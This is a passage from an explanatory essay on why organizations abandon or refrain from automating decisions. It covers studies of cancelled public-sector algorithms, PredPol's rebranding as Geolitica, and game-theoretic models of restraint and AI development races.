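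The two sides disagree most about whether anyone can build these systems safely. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe this was impossible. He did not say what evidence would persuade the company, and he gave no one outside it the power to decide.

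## What studies of abandoned systems found

Anthropic published essays and policies explaining its decisions to hold back models. Most organizations that stop automating, or never start, explain much less, so researchers have to work out what happened from news reports, court documents and interviews. Three studies have each done this for dozens of systems. They mostly found organizations that stopped after a system was in use, but they drew many of their cases from public controversies, which tend to be about systems in use.

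### When organizations stop

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) looked for government systems that agencies had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They asked experts for examples, searched the press and official documents, and finished collecting cases in September 2020. They then studied 12 of the cases in depth and interviewed 23 people.

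Redden and colleagues found 61 cases, more than half of them in policing and law. Agencies had stopped 31 systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoria that seemed to come before any use. Many of these concerned facial recognition, and Redden and colleagues warn that some of the police forces may already have tried it through suppliers such as Clearview AI. Without these 18 cases, the share that agencies stopped after putting a system into use rises from 51% to 72%.

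Chappidi and Singh found that an even higher share of abandonments, 85%, came after deployment. They searched a public repository of AI incidents, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025, and found 143 in which the organization's recorded response included a term such as "suspension" or "withdrawal". They removed 52 that did not involve AI or a lasting abandonment. In 77 of the remaining 91, the organization abandoned the system after deploying it.

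### The reasons on record

Redden and colleagues noted every factor that seemed to influence a decision, an average of 2.4 per system. The most common was the government's doubt about whether the system worked, which played a role in 31 cases. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, tried predictive policing software called PRECOBS for four years, commissioned an independent review and then dropped it. Criticism or protest from civil society was a factor in 26 cases, media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. The legal actions include nine city council bans as well as lawsuits. Officials' concerns about privacy, bias or fairness were a factor in only 13 cases.

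In Chappidi and Singh's public cases, ethical concerns were by far the most common factor. But their survey of practitioners also reached projects that never made the news. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned systems, plus five that went ahead although the respondent thought they should not have. The reasons were very different:

| Factor | Public cases (91) | Survey cases (17) |
|---|---|---|
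| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 48 | 8 |
| Legal concerns | 38 | 1 |
| Development difficulties | 26 | 14 |
| Lack of resources | 4 | 9 |
| Organizational dynamics | 3 | 9 |

The figures for public cases come from the paper's text. A table in the paper instead lists 45 for stakeholder feedback, 37 for legal concerns, 23 for development difficulties and 10 for organizational dynamics, but the overall pattern is the same.

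Ethical concerns figured in 89% of the public cases and in three of the 12 abandoned systems in the survey, or 25%. The figure for all 17 survey cases, 18%, is a less fair comparison because it includes five systems that went ahead.

The remaining gap is partly due to where the cases came from. The repository exists to record harm and controversy, so almost every entry includes an ethical complaint, whether or not it persuaded the organization to stop. The survey may understate ethical reasons, because respondents might rather mention a tight budget than a discriminatory model. Twelve cases are also far too few to estimate how common any reason is.

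Ethical and practical reasons for abandoning a system can be hard to separate, even for the people involved. One team abandoned a project to identify high-risk labor operations while it was still defining the problem. The team worried about discrimination and privacy, and it also could not measure what it wanted to predict.

### Six phases of a campaign

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines how organizations come to abandon algorithms, using timelines of 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. In 24 of the campaigns, at least one organization had abandoned the algorithm by the time of the study, while in the other 16 it was still in use.

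They identified six phases, though a campaign may skip some or go back to earlier ones. Pittsburgh's predictive policing program went through most of them:

- **Discovery:** people learn that a system exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh began its program with Carnegie Mellon University researchers in February 2017, but the public heard of it only in October 2018, when the researchers published a paper.
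- **Diagnosis:** critics gather evidence. Students at the university filed records requests and learned that nobody had meaningfully consulted the communities under surveillance.
- **Dissemination:** critics spread their findings. In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, the students held online teach-ins and collected about 3,600 signatures.
- **Dialogue:** the organization responds to its critics, or refuses to. Pittsburgh said that the pilot had ended and that it no longer used predictive policing.
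- **Decision:** the organization repairs the system, abandons it or leaves it alone, or a court or legislature decides instead. Pittsburgh's council voted to ban predictive policing in September 2020.
- **Death:** the organization stops using the system and deals with its effects, including past decisions.

In the last phase, organizations in the study usually did not reconsider decisions they had made with the algorithm or compensate the people affected. Britain's exam boards were an exception. In 2020 they replaced grades that an algorithm had assigned with teachers' assessments. In Arkansas, where an algorithm had cut disabled people's hours of home care, the state paid $460,000 to three people who had sued, but hundreds of others in a similar position received nothing.

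### Why some systems fell within days

Some organizations in the study gave up an algorithm within days of the first complaints, while others kept one for years. Johnson and colleagues identified seven factors that help explain the difference:

| Factor | When abandonment was faster or more likely |
|---|---|
| Users or subjects | The people affected use the product themselves |
| Value proposition | The owner states its purpose openly, so critics can challenge it |
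| Dependencies | Few other systems or procedures rely on the algorithm |
| Public notice | The owner announces its plans before deployment |
| Access | Outsiders can test the algorithm |
| Visibility of criticism | The press covers the complaints, or they spread online |
| Oversight | Lawmakers are willing to ban the practice |

The first factor explains why consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that agencies used on people who did not know about them. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa, the chatbot of the US National Eating Disorders Association, gave advice that could trigger an eating disorder. An executive at the association accused her of lying. Two days after the post, the association announced it would shut Tessa down. Anyone could check the complaint by talking to the chatbot, and nothing else depended on Tessa.

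Home care recipients in Arkansas could see that they had lost hours, but nobody in the state government could explain why. The recipients could not test the algorithm or switch to a competitor, and the state needed some way to allocate care. The state took three years to abandon the algorithm. Consumer products therefore had several advantages at once, and 40 cases are too few to tell which mattered most.

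Missouri disclosed its plans for a home care algorithm in advance, so legal aid groups and researchers could work with nurses to estimate its effects on 1,200 patients. Johnson and colleagues found that early public notice sometimes led government agencies to drop a system before it harmed anyone.

Court cases and enforcement by regulators took much longer than voluntary decisions, often several years. Lawyers had to find out how a hidden system worked, pay experts to examine it and apply laws written without algorithms in mind. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's care budgets, and their lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time, about a year's work for one lawyer. But people mostly sue organizations that refuse to stop, so these cases would probably have been slow anyway.

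Johnson and colleagues recommend explicit bans because legislatures can pass them faster than courts can interpret existing laws. This may underestimate the work behind a ban, since Redden and colleagues found that the city bans in their sample followed years of campaigning.

### PredPol's new name and new owner

When one customer drops a system, the vendor can usually keep selling it. In Arkansas, the state, not the algorithm's developer, paid the whole settlement. Johnson and colleagues call both displacement and reintroduction "reincarnation", and their main example is PredPol.

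Software from the company PredPol used crime reports to predict each day where and when crimes were most likely. Los Angeles police stopped using it in 2020, after a long campaign by the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition and a critical review by an inspector general. Other police forces kept using it. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analyzed 5.9 million PredPol predictions made for 38 law enforcement agencies since 2018 and found that the software disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighborhoods.

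In March 2021 PredPol renamed itself Geolitica. It also replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with "Data-Driven Community Policing". In an announcement on Santa Cruz Works' *Geolitica* page, the company said customers had helped it realize that its greatest value was in accountability and transparency rather than prediction. The product had changed somewhat too. In 2022 Geolitica offered a Californian police department three levels of service, and the department chose the cheapest. Only the most expensive level included automated daily guidance on where to patrol.

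The predictions were also poor, at least in Plainfield, New Jersey. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with crimes later reported there. Fewer than 100 of the predictions, or under 0.5%, were correct. The software made about 80 predictions a day, but the city never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day, so even perfect software would rarely have been right more than about a quarter of the time. Plainfield police paid $20,500 for the first year. A captain said they got rid of the software because they had hardly used it, if at all.

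Geolitica was due to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the police technology company formerly called ShotSpotter, had hired Geolitica's engineers and was moving Geolitica's customers to its own software for managing patrols. It was also acquiring patents, according to a WIRED report quoted in Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas By Acquiring Predictive Policing* (2023).

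SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought any of Geolitica's crime-prediction technology or code. It already had a rival forecasting tool, HunchLab, which it had bought in 2018 and sold as "ShotSpotter Missions", according to Security Sales & Integration's *ShotSpotter Acquires HunchLab to Apply AI-Enabled Crime Forecasting*.

SoundThinking now markets its ResourceRouter software, which it says uses machine learning to plan patrols, on a page called *Predictive Policing Alternatives*. Yet according to its *ResourceRouter FAQs*, the software gives police "crime forecasts", with a separate risk model for each type of crime. The company says it will not model crimes whose records are especially likely to reflect biased enforcement, which addresses one of the main criticisms of PredPol.

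PredPol's original code may be out of use, but its engineers and customers went to a company that also forecasts crime. A city that had only cancelled its PredPol contract could buy the successor's software without breaking any promise. Pittsburgh's ban covers the practice rather than a particular product, so it is harder to avoid, though a vendor could still argue that "patrol management" falls outside it.

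### What the samples cannot show

None of the studies can show how often organizations refrain from automating. The 91 abandonments in Chappidi and Singh's study are about 4% of the entries in the repository, but the repository counts incidents rather than systems. An organization that quietly rejects a proposal causes no incident, so it does not appear there.

Suppose organizations consider 1,000 systems. They quietly reject 300, build 700 and later abandon 35 of those. If researchers find 30 of the 35 later abandonments but only five of the 300 early rejections, 86% of the cases in their sample will involve a deployed system, even though 90% of all the decisions to reject or abandon a system came before deployment. The 85% that Chappidi and Singh report could therefore be accurate for public cases and badly wrong for organizations in general.

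The samples over-represent scandals, because journalists and campaigners write about them. They also favor English-speaking countries. Redden and colleagues' 61 systems included 33 in North America and ten in the United Kingdom. The three studies are also not fully independent. Johnson and colleagues searched the same incident repository as Chappidi and Singh, and share the PredPol, SyRI and Pittsburgh cases with Redden and colleagues.

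Two of the studies mainly collected systems that organizations had stopped, so they cannot show that press coverage or protest caused the decisions to stop them. Robodebt also attracted heavy criticism in the press, but it continued for almost three more years. Johnson and colleagues' sample is better for testing this because it includes algorithms that survived a campaign. But they chose cases with plenty of public documentation, and they did not measure how much each factor mattered.

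The studies also provide little evidence of how often abandoned systems return. Chappidi and Singh limited their 91 cases to systems that appeared to have ended for good. They left out systems that organizations had brought back, such as Uber's self-driving cars, which stopped operating in Tempe, Arizona, and then resumed in Pittsburgh.

Redden and colleagues recommend public registers of government algorithms, which Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York already had. A complete register would let researchers calculate what share of deployed systems agencies later abandon. Researchers would also need a record of rejected proposals to find out how often agencies decide not to build a system.

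### How agencies decide not to build

Researchers can study some of these decisions through interviews. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed staff at US public agencies about how they decide whether to build or adopt AI tools. Chappidi and Singh report that the interviews showed strong pressure from outside organizations and a gap between the concerns of frontline workers and those of people with more power in the agency. A caseworker who doubts a system may therefore have little say in whether the agency buys it.

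In a few of the cases Redden and colleagues studied, officials rejected systems early. New Zealand's minister of social development decided not to go ahead with software for predicting which children were at risk of abuse, after hearing concerns. Los Angeles County dropped a child welfare tool after a pilot because officials could not see how the tool's inputs affected a family's score.

Whether an organization builds a system often depends on who happens to be in charge. Most of the practitioners Chappidi and Singh surveyed reported no formal process for making this decision. Chappidi and Singh also note that most guides to responsible AI explain how to build a system well but not how to decide whether to build one.

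The person who sees a problem often cannot stop the project, and five systems went ahead despite a practitioner's doubts. One respondent warned a client that a tool for extracting details from leases might invent information, but the client, the respondent wrote, "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

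## What keeps an organization from automating when its rivals do

The client who went ahead with the lease tool presumably expected to gain more from it than its mistakes would cost. An organization that weighs the two in this way refrains from automating a decision as long as

gain from automating < chance of a serious failure × cost of that failure to the organization.

The last three words matter. Robodebt's false debts cost recipients dearly for years before they cost the Australian government anything.

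### How a rival changes the decision

Suppose software would save a health insurer £3 million a year by reviewing claims. Each year the software has a 2% chance of a serious failure, such as a wave of wrongful denials, that would cost £200 million. The expected loss is £4 million a year, more than the saving, so the insurer keeps its human reviewers.

Then a rival automates, cuts its premiums and takes customers who were worth £2 million a year in profit. The insurer can win them back only by automating too. Automating would now gain it £5 million, more than the £4 million expected loss, so it automates even though the software is no safer than before. An army that falls behind its rivals loses battles, and it may fear defeat so much that it would automate despite almost any risk of failure.

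A rival can also give the insurer reason not to automate. If the rival's software fails in public, the insurer learns that failure is more likely than it thought, and it may gain the rival's customers.

The table shows the yearly profit of one of two identical insurers, after subtracting the expected cost of failures. Each makes £10 million if neither automates.

| | The other insurer abstains | The other insurer automates |
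|---|---|---|
| This insurer abstains | £10 million (R) | £8 million (S) |
| This insurer automates | £11 million (T) | £9 million (P) |

An insurer that automates alone saves £3 million, takes £2 million from its rival and loses an average of £4 million to failures, so its profit rises from £10 million to £11 million. If both automate, neither takes customers from the other, and each earns £9 million. Automating earns an insurer £1 million more than abstaining, whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if neither automated. The letters follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*: R is the reward for mutual restraint, S the "sucker" payoff for abstaining alone, T the temptation to automate alone, and P the punishment when both automate.

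### When rivals can restrain each other

The two insurers compete every year, so each can refrain from automating as long as the other does, and automate permanently if the other automates. Whether this threat works depends on how much they value future profits. Let d be the value today, in pounds, of £1 of next year's profit. d is lower for an insurer that is impatient or expects the competition to end soon.

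An insurer that keeps abstaining earns R every year, which is worth R/(1 − d) today. One that breaks the arrangement earns T in the first year and P in every later year, worth T + dP/(1 − d). Abstaining is at least as good if

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the two insurers, the threshold is (11 − 10)/(11 − 9), or one half. Georges, in *Cooperation in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma*, gets the same threshold from payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. Most firms value next year's profit at much more than half of this year's, so restraint looks easy to sustain, though both insurers will automate if each expects the other to. In laboratory experiments surveyed in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), people cooperated more often when the payoffs made lasting cooperation possible.

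The threat of punishment stops working if both sides know when the game will end. Nobody can punish a breach in the last round, so both sides defect then. Georges explains that neither side then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An army that expects one decisive war, or an AI company that expects one system to settle the competition, is close to a last round.

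Slow detection weakens restraint too. If a breach takes k years to come to light, the insurer that commits it earns T for k years instead of one, and the condition becomes

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The lowest d that sustains restraint then rises from 0.50 if a breach is discovered after one year to 0.71 after two years and 0.87 after five. An insurer with a d of 0.9 would keep its word if breaches were discovered within six years, but not if discovery took seven. *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (2025) models a similar delay, in which news of a breach passes from player to player and can arrive after the game has ended.

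In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the Texas A&M University economist Gan applies this problem to a pause in AI development agreed by two countries. In Gan's main example, at the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Two years later it would need only 5.7 months, because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at first but too slow a year into the pause, when catching up would take 8.6 months.

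Inspections can deter cheating without being perfect. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of discovery in time is just enough to remove the incentive to cheat at the start of the pause, because a country that is caught falls back into a race that leaves it worse off. But inspections cost money, and they have to become more intensive as the time to respond shrinks. The agreement is worth its cost to both countries for about 19 months, or almost 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the direction of these effects is more informative than the exact figures.

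### Is AI development a race?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random level of capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

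Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team also adds to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises it to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk disappears with two teams and falls to 60% with five.

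The race becomes more dangerous when rivals know each other's capability. For two teams with full enmity, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts its safety the most. This is consistent with the finding that restraint depends on detecting breaches, since detecting a breach requires knowing whether a rival is keeping its promise, not how close it is to winning. In practice, though, an inspector sent to check the promise may also find out who is ahead.

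Armstrong and colleagues assume that no team can abstain and that there is a single race with a single winner. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, question those assumptions. AI development may have no finish line, and companies that arrive late can copy the leader's research and avoid its mistakes. If being first is worth little, a company has less reason to cut corners. But Askell and colleagues note that very fast progress would make development more like a game played once, in which future punishment matters little.

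Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, identify five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety: each trusts the other to cooperate, both gain a lot if they do (a higher R), neither loses much by being careful alone (a higher S), neither gains much by being careless alone (a lower T), and both suffer if neither is careful (a lower P).

In a single year, trust alone would not keep the two insurers from automating, because automating would pay each £1 million more even if it were certain that the other would abstain. A penalty of more than £1 million a year for automating would make abstaining the better choice whatever the rival did. Liability would do the same if it raised the cost of a serious failure from £200 million to more than £250 million. Askell and colleagues think that regulation, liability and customers' demands together explain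 why drug companies, which also profit from speed, have not competed by making their products less safe.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) doubts that AI is an arms race. Suppose two countries can each build a powerful AI at a cost of 1. If either builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs both countries 10. If there is no disaster, a country that built alone takes 10 from the other. On average, a country then loses 1 if it builds alone, 6 if both build, and 10 if only the other builds. If neither builds, neither loses anything. Each country should therefore build only if it expects the other to build.

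With Grace's payoffs, a country should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45%, never build if it is above 90%, and copy its rival if it is in between. If one country puts the chance at 30% and the other at 60%, the first will build and the second will follow, though the second would have preferred that neither did. Persuading the less worried country of the danger may therefore achieve more than restraint by the more worried one.

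### The eight cases compared

| Case | Who imposed abstention | Who bears the burden of proof | What rivals gain | Are breaches visible? | Who can reverse it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | Councils, some vendors, a police chief | Objectors, until a ban passes | Sales, for other vendors | Seldom | Councils, legislatures, voters, vendors | Many bans remain; some reversed or evaded |
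| Welfare scoring and debts | A Dutch court, Amsterdam, the Australian government | The state for SyRI; recipients under Robodebt | Nothing | False debts yes, hidden scores no | Governments and legislatures | Three systems ended; other automation continues |
| Criminal courts | Legislatures, higher courts, voters | Usually the defendant | Nothing | Seldom | Legislatures and higher courts | Scores advise judges |
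| Health insurance denials | State legislatures | Usually the patient | Cheaper denials | Seldom | Legislatures, sometimes Congress | Clinicians must decide, but may do so in seconds |
| Airline cockpits | Regulators | Manufacturers | Possible savings on relief pilots | Yes | Regulators | Two pilots remain |
| Autonomous weapons | The Pentagon, some suppliers | Mostly objectors | Battles, or contracts | Hardly ever | The Pentagon, each supplier | Review but no ban; Google dropped its pledge |
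| Nuclear launch | National leaders | No formal rule | Little, if retaliation is assured | No | Leaders; Congress for US law | People decide, as far as outsiders know |
| AI companies' models | The companies | Mostly those who want a halt | Customers and a technical lead | Only partly | The companies | Short delays; weaker promises |

Decisions not to automate have lasted best in airline cockpits and nuclear launch. Every competing airline must follow the two-pilot rule, so none can gain by breaking it openly. No similar law binds all the nuclear powers, but those that can retaliate after an attack gain little by automating the decision to launch.

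Rivals also had nothing to gain in the welfare and court cases, yet Australia ran Robodebt for years. Budget savings can be a reason to automate even without competition. Anthropic, by contrast, kept its two limits on military use even though rivals could take its contracts and the government threatened much larger losses. Eight cases this different cannot establish which factor matters most, but they can show where each proposed support for restraint fails.

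### What supports abstention

A law affects an organization's decision to automate only if breaking it is likely to have consequences. Binding law works in aviation partly because an airline cannot easily hide a missing pilot. San Francisco's ban on facial recognition was equally binding on the police, but officers got around it through other agencies and faced no consequences from the city.

The burden of proof on manufacturers decided the outcome at EASA. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy placed a similar burden on the company for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. But a burden of proof needs a judge with no stake in the answer, and Anthropic judged its own proposals. It changed the policy in 2026.

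Liability makes failures more expensive for whoever pays. Robert Williams's lawsuit, for example, led Detroit police to restrict arrests based on face searches. In Arkansas, though, the state paid the whole settlement over its home care algorithm, so the developer had little reason to stop selling it. Liability is also limited, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If the insurer in the example had only £100 million, its expected loss would be £2 million a year instead of £4 million, and it would automate even without a rival. Askell and colleagues worry that AI companies may discount the risk of a catastrophe for this reason.

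Pilots have shown how much an organized profession can do to resist automation. Doctors are organized too, but those employed by Cigna signed claim denials in batches. They worked for the company that saved money from the denials, and they never met the patients. A profession is a better safeguard when its members can refuse to take part without losing their jobs.

Public disgust kept Chicago and Detroit from switching on live facial recognition systems they had already bought. That disgust can fade quickly when people become more afraid of something else. New Orleans allowed facial recognition again less than two years after banning it, after violent crime rose. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* finds, in case studies of technologies people have held back, that social norms are especially strong when they support enforceable rules. For example, if a drug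 company had infected volunteers with covid without approval, it would probably have been fined and lost its standing in medicine.

Weak performance ended Amsterdam's Smart Check, but British police kept their face search tool after tests showed much higher error rates for Black and Asian people. Poor performance leads an organization to stop when the errors harm the organization itself or embarrass its officials. It is also the reason not to automate that is most likely to disappear, since engineers are working to improve performance.

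Finally, an organization can refuse to automate only if someone can still do the work. Amsterdam could end its pilot because it still had caseworkers to screen applications. HMRC dropped its payroll check when experienced staff were unavailable. But an organization with trained staff may still automate, as the Australian department did when it bypassed its own experienced reviewers to launch Robodebt. An organization that automates may also stop training replacements, which makes going back to human decisions more expensive each year.

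### Technologies that people held back

The cases in the table are recent, but organizations and governments have refrained from pursuing technologies for centuries. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, collects examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. Nobody built the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

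Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons governments built and rarely hear about those that were never built. They may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. His longer list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need further analysis. Some look more like ordinary commercial failures than restraint. For instance, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to the masculine image of petrol cars, but the batteries of the time were also poor.

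In his cases, governments stopped because of cost, infighting, treaties, public pressure or fear of the risks, often several at once. This makes the cases weaker evidence of moral restraint, but it suggests more ways to bring restraint about, since a budget committee or a rival department can stop a project that no treaty covers.

Grace adds examples from medicine and biology. Few people have tried to clone humans or edit the genes of embryos, although a country that did so might gain an advantage over others. Countries with very different cultures adopted similar limits without an explicit agreement. The temptation to defect, as defined in the two-player table, may have been smaller than it looked, because the scientists would have lost their reputations or gone to prison.

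It is often hard to identify which organization gains from a technology. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its own cases show strong resistance to temptation. One case is geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, for example by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. It might bring $1 trillion to $10 trillion in benefits a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. But those benefits would be spread around the world, so whoever paid for the project would receive only part of them. The abstention condition depends on the gain to the organization that decides, so a technology worth trillions to humanity may not tempt any single organization.

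AI companies can sell what they build, so their temptation is much more direct. Maas points to other differences. Past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to pay off, had no profitable uses along the way and belonged to a single institution. AI has many developers and earns money at every stage. Forbidden AI projects are also harder for regulators to recognize than a half-built nuclear reactor, since a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

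### The victims of abstention

Refusing to automate can also hurt people if the human process is slower or makes more mistakes. In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation suggested that an algorithm could have jailed far fewer defendants without increasing missed hearings. If that is right, many people were jailed because judges kept the decision, though none of them could know that an algorithm would have released them. Amsterdam's caseworkers, who took over again after Smart Check, were also biased.

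Holding back can do much more harm in medicine. In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine sooner. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows whether researchers would have found a vaccine without the ban, or how many lives it would have saved.

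Regulators have little reason to count the people harmed when they refuse something good. They take the blame when they approve something that goes wrong, but AI Impacts notes that they get little credit when an approval goes well and are not held accountable for refusing something good. A rule that puts the burden of proof on the proposer has the same bias. It protects people from a dangerous machine, but when the machine is better than the human process, it also keeps the worse process in place until there is evidence for the machine.

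Sometimes evidence about a technology is missing because people have refused to try it. Opponents of geoengineering experiments object that nobody has shown the technology to be safe, though small experiments are one way to find out. From about 1970, public opposition and regulation reduced the number of nuclear plants that companies built, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely.

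A lower error rate is not enough to justify automating, because the comparison also has to include what happens after the first decision and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose officials decide 10,000 benefit claims and get 600 wrong, while software would get 400 wrong. If claimants can explain their circumstances to an official and get half of the mistakes corrected, 300 remain. If the software's decisions are so hard to challenge that only a tenth of its mistakes are corrected, 360 remain.

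An agency can collect this evidence while leaving the decision to officials. It can have officials and software judge the same cases, act only on the officials' decisions, and have independent experts check a sample of both. Amsterdam's pilot project did not compare them this way. EASA's plan to test alertness monitors on flights with two pilots comes closer. If the software proves better, officials' avoidable mistakes will have harmed people during the trial, so the agency should decide in advance how much evidence it needs and when it will end the trial.
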